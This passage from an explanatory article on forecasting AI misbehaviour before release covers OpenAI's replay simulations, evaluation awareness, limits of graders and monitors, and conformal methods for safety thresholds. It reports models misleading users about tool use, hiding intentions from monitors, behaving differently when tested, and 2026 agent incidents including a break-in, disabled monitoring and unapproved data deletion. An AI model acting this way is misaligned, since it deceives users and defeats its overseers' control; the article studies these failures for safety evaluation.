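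The forecasts also correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and model. Much of this correlation arises because some categories are a hundred times as common as others for every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the observed rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies.

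| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, whereas assuming no change would have missed it. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, when they rose by a fifth. On average, such gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out, so the forecasts were no better overall than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). The forecasts were also too low in eight of the eleven content categories.

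Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. That comparison favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those categories. The simulation did better in only three of the other nine. A developer can't tell before release which categories will change a lot, so it can't know when to trust the simulation over the old rates.

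### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This probably does little harm by itself, but it misleads the user about where an answer came from. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their audit found calculator hacking, so the method could have revealed it before release.

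For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast for the same behaviour was far too low. It was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast also implied a drop of about 85% from GPT-5.2, but the rate tripled. Chance cannot explain the gap, because 200,000 replays would give about 70 cases at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 and only three or four at the forecast rate.

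Even if calculator hacking is left out, the old rates have a slightly better total score than the simulation, mainly because of the forecast for fabricated facts.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can fail because users talk about different things after the release, or because the replay does not reproduce how the model runs in production. The first is a change in inputs, like the covariate shift described earlier, and the second resembles the sim-to-real gap of a robot. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran an additional simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to conversations from its own deployment. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

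forecast ÷ observed rate = (rate in old conversations ÷ rate in new conversations) × (rate in new conversations ÷ observed rate)

Both rates in the first ratio come from replays, so that ratio measures only the effect of the changed conversations. The two rates in the second ratio are for the same model and mix of conversations, so any difference between them comes from the replay environment.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so it must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the replays differently from the production system, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so a difference in how that tool worked would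 plausibly affect it more than, say, hateful language.

This is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what users will ask. It also suggests that engineers can check the method before release by replaying the current model's conversations through the current model and seeing whether this reproduces the known rates. Forecasts for the next model deserve little trust in any category that fails this check.

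Changes in the conversations still affect how often a model misbehaves. For the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. The researchers conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

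Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, or its tendency to reason as if it were. It can make a danger estimate too low, because a model that behaves well only during tests will behave worse in production. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen.

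| | Real traffic | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The conventional tests were easy to recognize from features such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a particular file. Replays avoid this by using messages that real people wrote. The production conversations that the model mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

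The model showed slightly less awareness of being tested in the replays than in real use. A reply in a forum discussion of the paper attributes this to tool errors, which can make a model suspect a test in both settings. Similar awareness rates show only that the model treats replays much like real conversations. The forecasts can still be inaccurate, as the one for calculator hacking was.

The problem has become more pressing for newer models. When Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way, Transformer reports.

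### Simulated tools for agents

Replaying a coding agent is harder than replaying a chat because one session can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files, networks and earlier commands. Running the new model's commands on live systems during the simulation could delete data or leak passwords, but if the commands didn't run, the model would soon detect that something was wrong.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the result of each command. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. The tool simulator could use four kinds of information:

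- the record of the original session, so that an identical command can get the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where harmless commands can actually run
- a database of real commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

A third model judged the simulation's realism by trying to tell the real ending of a session from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the extra information and in 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed.

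Even if simulated sessions end realistically, their rates of misbehaviour could be wrong, because the simulator might produce too few of the odd failures that lead an agent to overstep. To check the rates, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones only just within the margins of error. The same method predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories.

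### Forecasts from public chats

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. On average, forecasts from these chats were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private chats. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

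Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader worked without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. The increase was larger for some categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because the reasoning is often the only place where the uncertainty appears.

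Public chats are a poor guide to how models behave as agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few involved tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six categories linked to agents were about 37 times as large as in the others. The exact figure is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6 over all eight misalignment categories, including those six. The two numbers presumably come from different calculations, but both analyses suggest the same weakness.

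### Errors that the check cannot reveal

The same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, so its mistakes can cancel out. If it recognizes only half of all fabricated facts, and the true rate is 200 per 100,000 in both the replays and production, the forecast and the measurement will both be 100 per 100,000. The forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. The check tests whether replays resemble production, but only a separate review of the replies, ideally by people, can show whether the grader is right. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

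Grader errors bias a comparison between two models when the grader is more accurate on one than on the other. Many of the labels depend on the model's written reasoning. If a new model writes less about its intentions, the grader will miss more of its misbehaviour, and the new model will seem safer than the old one.

The method does not work for very rare harms. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. By the rule of three, finding no cases in a million replays is still consistent with a rate of three per million. If a service produced a billion replies a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would happen about 100 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and then correcting the estimate, as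 the Michigan traffic simulator does with dangerous manoeuvres.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. For GPT-5.4, the researchers concluded that no new kind appeared in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases on average, and fewer than 10 only 0.5% of the time. The conclusion relies on the assumption that the audit always detects a new behaviour with at least 10 examples. The only evidence for this assumption is that the audit detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

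The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, though early trials with several replies did not improve the forecasts. Old conversations contain no requests that depend on abilities or tools only the new model has.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has checked them less completely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report for those models, states that the company could not fairly validate its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much that the old estimates and the new measurements could not be compared. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only model for which OpenAI had finalised forecasts before seeing the outcomes and then scored them.

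For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies on mental health would fall by about 40%. It expected no other significant change in disallowed content. Its significance test has a 10% false-positive rate in each category, so with about ten categories, one significant change could easily arise by chance. The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content. It was 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance.

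OpenAI also simulated its own employees' coding sessions and predicted that Sol would more often take "severity 3" actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. These include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. When employees then used Sol, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. This result is the closest to a confirmed forecast for agents, but OpenAI does not state the rates in the text. Some of the replayed sessions also came from an earlier version of Sol, which made the test easier than predicting a model's behaviour only from its predecessor's sessions.

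OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating intentions in its reasoning, so some of the drop could come from monitors missing more misbehaviour rather than from better behaviour. OpenAI cites other tests in which Astra respected security limits better than Sol, which makes a real improvement more likely but does not establish its size.

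### The agent incidents disclosed in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents went beyond what anyone had asked. The best documented is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of OpenAI's technical report, an unreleased research model led the break-in and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI was testing both internally without the safeguards it uses for its public models. The agents behaved worst when given a task that may have been impossible and a great deal of time and computation for reasoning.

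OpenAI's pre-release estimates captured part of this tendency. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.6 document that Sol was more persistent than its predecessor and sometimes got around restrictions, probably in part because of the highest reasoning settings. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company also said that before the Hugging Face incident it had seen and reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways.

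A warning that severe actions will become more common is much less specific than a forecast of a break-in at another company. The published estimates gave no probability for such an event, and the method was poorly suited to producing one. The replayed sessions came from employees doing ordinary coding work, while the incident arose in tests with tasks that may have been impossible and, in some cases, far larger reasoning budgets. The distribution shift therefore occurred within OpenAI. The leading model was also unreleased, so a forecast of its behaviour after release would have come too late.

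Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had run their own message board on a German wiki. That month, OpenAI published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

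OpenAI has since added safeguards that do not depend on a correct forecast. It monitors all tool use by Astra models inside the company and pages staff who can stop the work. It also monitors tool use by Astra's customers for misaligned behaviour. New models must pass alignment tests before employees can use them.

The incidents also show that checking forecasts against production misses harms that nobody notices. OpenAI rated two of the four October cases as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events, so the public count depends largely on what OpenAI chooses to report.

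## What each kind of check can and cannot find

OpenAI found a 21-fold error by comparing its forecasts with results in production, but this comparison could not reveal the grader's mistakes. The other checks used in these cases also have limits.

| Check | What it needs | An error it caught | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out simulated test | Simulated or staged cases kept out of training | A hijack detector missed 65.5% of attacks in an unfamiliar banking domain | Anything the simulator leaves out |
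| Second simulator | Different or more realistic physics | Race-car policies broke their cost limit once the simulation included tyre forces | An omission that both simulators share |
| Paired simulated and physical runs | A physical system and the same tests in both places | A model car failed 25 of 86 tests that had gone cleanly in simulation | Rare failures, and conditions absent from the track |
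| Set of real incidents | Dangerous actions that someone noticed and recorded | A permission checker allowed 9 of 52 overreaching actions | Mistakes on actions that nobody noticed |
| Outside benchmark | Cases and an answer key from outside the company | In Claude Code, 51 out-of-scope file edits skipped the checker | How often such cases come up in ordinary use |
| Frozen forecast compared with production | A forecast fixed in advance, and the same measurement after release | Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted | Behaviour the grader fails to recognize, and very rare harms |
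| Test on logged data | Recorded sessions with known outcomes | Consequence predictors with high accuracy missed many risky actions | What an agent does after a warning |
| Accident investigation | A crash and access to the recordings | Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions | How often the same fault occurs without a crash |

A second simulator helps most when it includes something important that the first leaves out. RAMU, the robust training method mentioned earlier, performed about as well as SPiDR in standard simulated tasks with altered physics. But As and colleagues found a clear gap between the two methods in the more realistic race-car simulator and on the physical Go1, where RAMU fell in most trials. Stocco and colleagues suggest testing in several simulators with different weaknesses.

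Outside tests are most informative when the developer cannot tune the system to them. Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of attacks on its permission checker and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, the checker caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. Trajectory Labs tried 72 planted instructions ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, 72 instructions without a success put the true success rate below about 4%. The bound would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but repeated attempts with the same instruction are not.

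Tests on logged data cannot measure how a system reacts to a danger estimate. When Zhao and colleagues let agents consult a predictor during digital office work, the agents changed their planned action 88% to 95% of the time. Safety improved in at most 20% of cases, though the researchers calculated the two figures on different bases. A test on logged data would have measured the quality of the predictions, but not whether the agents' changes improved safety.

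### Missing outcomes

When a checker blocks an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, so only actions that go ahead have a known outcome, or label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to the data, which come from the same decisions that a new system is meant to improve. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives an example from the courts, where records show whether defendants missed a hearing only for those a judge released. A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work from 1983.

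Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The checker blocks 80 of the harmful actions and 50 harmless ones. The other 20 harmful actions go ahead, and someone notices all of them. The log then contains 20 harmful actions out of 9,870, or 0.2%, although 1% of the proposed actions were harmful.

The bias is worse when engineers use the same log to compare checkers. Suppose a candidate replacement would catch 10 of the 20 harmful actions that went ahead, but only 20 of the 80 that the current checker blocked.

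| Checker | Caught among the 20 that went ahead | Caught among the 80 blocked | Apparent catch rate | True catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 80 | 0% | 80% |
| Candidate | 10 | 20 | 50% | 30% |

The current checker scores zero because outcomes are known only for actions it allowed. The candidate looks better but would let through 70 harmful actions, while the current checker lets through 20.

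A count of blocks does not separate prevented harm from false alarms, so it is not evidence that a checker is useful or that it doesn't slow legitimate work. Anthropic nevertheless presents such a count as evidence of both, reporting that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block.

Without further assumptions, the log gives only a range for the checker's miss rate. If all 130 blocked actions were harmful, the checker missed 20 of 150 harmful actions, or 13%. If none were, it missed all 20, or 100%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of this kind for more general measures of error. It obtains a single value only by assuming that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of going ahead.

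Both assumptions often fail. A user may stop an agent from deleting a branch because a colleague told them it was still in use, and the log does not show that reason. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when people easily recognize a case as one to stop, its outcome stays hidden and the case never enters the labelled data. An automated checker with a fixed threshold has this problem for every action that scores above the threshold, because it blocks all of them.

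### Silent running and random review

One remedy is to run the estimate without acting on it, which is called a silent trial or shadow mode. *AI as an intervention* describes such trials in medicine, where the model's output has no influence on treatment. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports an example from Britain's National Health Service, in which radiologists could not see the software's output and researchers reviewed it afterwards.

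Silent running provides outcomes for cases both above and below the threshold, but it also lets the harm happen. In the example above, all 100 harmful actions would go ahead. Silent running is therefore most suitable before launch, while an existing safeguard is still in place. However, that safeguard also affects the outcomes. If a collision predictor runs silently behind a human driver, the driver's braking prevents some of the predicted crashes, so the predictor's warnings may seem exaggerated.

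A silent trial also cannot show what people or agents would do with the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can measure diagnostic performance on incoming cases and reveal technical faults, but cannot directly establish that pathologists would save time. Measuring performance also requires labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a classifier for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, flagged 0.05% of production traffic in shadow mode, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The lower rate means fewer interruptions, but it does not show how many flags were correct or how many attacks the classifier missed.

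Once a system is deployed, reviewers can label a random sample of its decisions, including actions that raised no alarm. This is slow when harm is rare. In the example, reviewing 1,000 of the allowed actions would uncover about two harmful ones.

Reviewers can find more of the missed actions by concentrating on high scores, but this gives a poor estimate of how many harmful actions have low scores. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed actions are among the 500 allowed actions closest to the threshold. Reviewers check all 500, plus a random 500 of the remaining 9,370. Because the random sample covers about one in 19 of those remaining actions, they count each harmful action in it as about 19. They will find the 15, but there is a 76% chance that they find none of the other five. If they find one, their estimate jumps from 15 to 34.

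Blocked actions never run, so their real outcomes can't be observed. Reviewers can judge them from the record, or engineers can run them in a sandbox, which reveals the immediate effects but may differ from the live system. For minor hazards, an operator could let a random 5% of flagged actions go ahead and count each outcome 20 times, since each represents 20 flagged actions. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers avoided the problem by planting commands already known to be dangerous, but such a test gives a miss rate only for the kind of danger planted.

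### Alarms based only on inputs

Because labels are expensive, many monitors look for changes in the inputs or in the model's confidence. These monitors can detect that something has changed, but they can't measure accuracy without an assumption about how it changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this for any classifier in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the old distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, and how common each input is in the new environment, we can't determine accuracy there without an assumption that specifies the new probability of each label given the input.

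For example, suppose a detector flagged 450 of 500 dangerous cases and 150 of 500 safe ones in testing. In use, it flags 360 of every 1,000 cases instead of 600. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Per 1,000 cases in use | Only the base rate changed | Only the mix of inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 100 | 350 |
| Dangerous cases flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Safe cases flagged | 270 | 90 |
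| Dangerous cases missed | 10 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 83% |

If only the base rate changed, the detector still flags 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. If only the inputs changed, 75% of flagged cases and 12.5% of unflagged cases are still dangerous. The unlabelled data are identical under both explanations, so a method that estimates accuracy from those data alone can be right under only one of them. Garg and colleagues prove the same result for an example with continuous measurements. If the relation between input and danger may also change, almost any accuracy is possible.

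Average Thresholded Confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates a model's error rate on new cases from its confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. If the model was wrong on 8% of old cases, and 8% had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 20% of new cases then fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 20%. In tests on image and text collections, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts. The estimate also does not separate misses from false alarms.

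Some earlier methods use labelled examples from several other environments to estimate accuracy from the distance between old and new inputs. Garg and colleagues found that the relation between distance and accuracy varied with the type of shift.

In the robot experiments described earlier, some of Xu and colleagues' detectors raised false alarms on almost every successful run in unfamiliar scenes, while Nakamura and colleagues' safety filter failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags that apparently looked familiar. An input alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the danger estimate still works.

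### Recalibration with real labels

A model that is carefully calibrated before release may still need repair afterwards. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration holds up when the data changes, using images, text and advertising data. The image tests used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence levels by one factor chosen on held-out data, worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion increased.

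Ensembles of separately trained networks stayed better calibrated under strong distortion, but single networks with twice as many filters did not. An ensemble of five networks provided most of the benefit. In 2026, Pham and colleagues tested a guard model on unfamiliar formats and found the same weakness in using a single factor.

Engineers can make a more direct repair with labels from the new environment. Suppose they find that 40 of 200 cases rated at 10% were dangerous. The observed risk is 20%, so the estimated odds should be multiplied by 2.25. If the same factor applies at other levels, an estimate of 50% becomes 69%. A few hundred labels are useful because engineers need to estimate only one number, although the true risk in this group could still be anywhere from 15% to 26%. The correction cannot improve the ranking of cases, and it will be biased if the labels come only from actions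 that the system allowed.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal thresholds lose their guarantee when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore it for one kind of change by giving each calibration case a weight:

weight = how common the input is in the new environment ÷ how common it was in the old one

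Suppose a robot has 50 successful calibration runs, 40 in bright rooms and 10 in dim ones. It then moves to a building where half of successful runs take place in dim rooms. Each bright run gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and each dim run gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. For a 10% false-alarm target, the threshold is the lowest score such that runs scoring at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new run, whose score is treated as infinite.

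Without weights, four calibration runs of any kind may score above the threshold. With weights, and a new run in a dim room, the limit is four bright runs or one dim run. The result is also less certain, because a few runs now matter much more than the rest. A common formula for the effective number of runs is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Here it gives 32, so the 50 weighted runs are worth about 32 ordinary ones.

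Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Their prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on similar data, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time after the same change.

The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift. In practice, engineers would have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, and weighting cannot correct for a kind of room that is missing from the calibration runs. The method also assumes that the same input still has the same consequences, so it cannot correct for an icy road that looks merely wet.

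### Adaptive conformal inference

If outcomes arrive continuously, a system can adjust its threshold without knowing what kind of shift has occurred. For example, suppose a car predicts every second how close it will come to another vehicle during the next second. It also gives a lower limit for that gap, which should be wrong 10% of the time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error target α with a working value αₜ and update it after each outcome:

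αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the gap was smaller than the limit and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower αₜ produces a more cautious limit. With α = 0.1 and the paper's γ = 0.005, an error lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005. One error therefore cancels nine correct predictions, which keeps the error rate near 10%.

The guarantee after T predictions is

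|share of errors − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) ÷ (Tγ)

The proof depends on αₜ always staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below 0, the limit becomes so cautious that it cannot be wrong, and the next update raises αₜ. If αₜ rises above 1, the limit is certain to be wrong, and the next update lowers αₜ. The total change in αₜ is therefore bounded, and it equals γ times the difference between the expected and actual number of errors, so that difference cannot keep growing.

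With these settings and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181 ÷ T. Whatever the shift, the error rate is guaranteed to be within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions, and within 1.8 points after 10,000. In forecasts of share-price volatility, the adaptive method stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed method did not. With larger steps, the method adapts faster, but its limit swings between too cautious and too lax.

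*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. The paper also lists several later extensions. The method needs an outcome for every prediction, but a blocked action provides none, and a car that brakes records the gap it had while braking, not the gap it would have had otherwise.

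The average error rate can meet its target even if the limit fails every time in the conditions that matter most. Suppose the target is 1% and the car spends 100 of 10,000 seconds on ice. If the limit is wrong during every second on ice and right at all other times, the error rate is exactly 1%. The rule also counts all errors equally, so a gap 10 centimetres smaller than predicted counts the same as a collision.

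Quiet periods also make the system less cautious. In the 10% example, 100 correct predictions in a row raise αₜ from 0.10 to 0.15, and the next moment may be the first dangerous one of the trip. An error at that moment lowers αₜ only to 0.1455.

Engineers could run a separate rule for severe events, with a much lower target error rate, but it would take a long time to give a useful guarantee. At the same step size, guaranteeing an error rate within 0.1 percentage points of a 0.1% target requires about 200,000 predictions, or 56 hours of driving. Even then, the rule would become more cautious only after a severe event that it had failed to predict.
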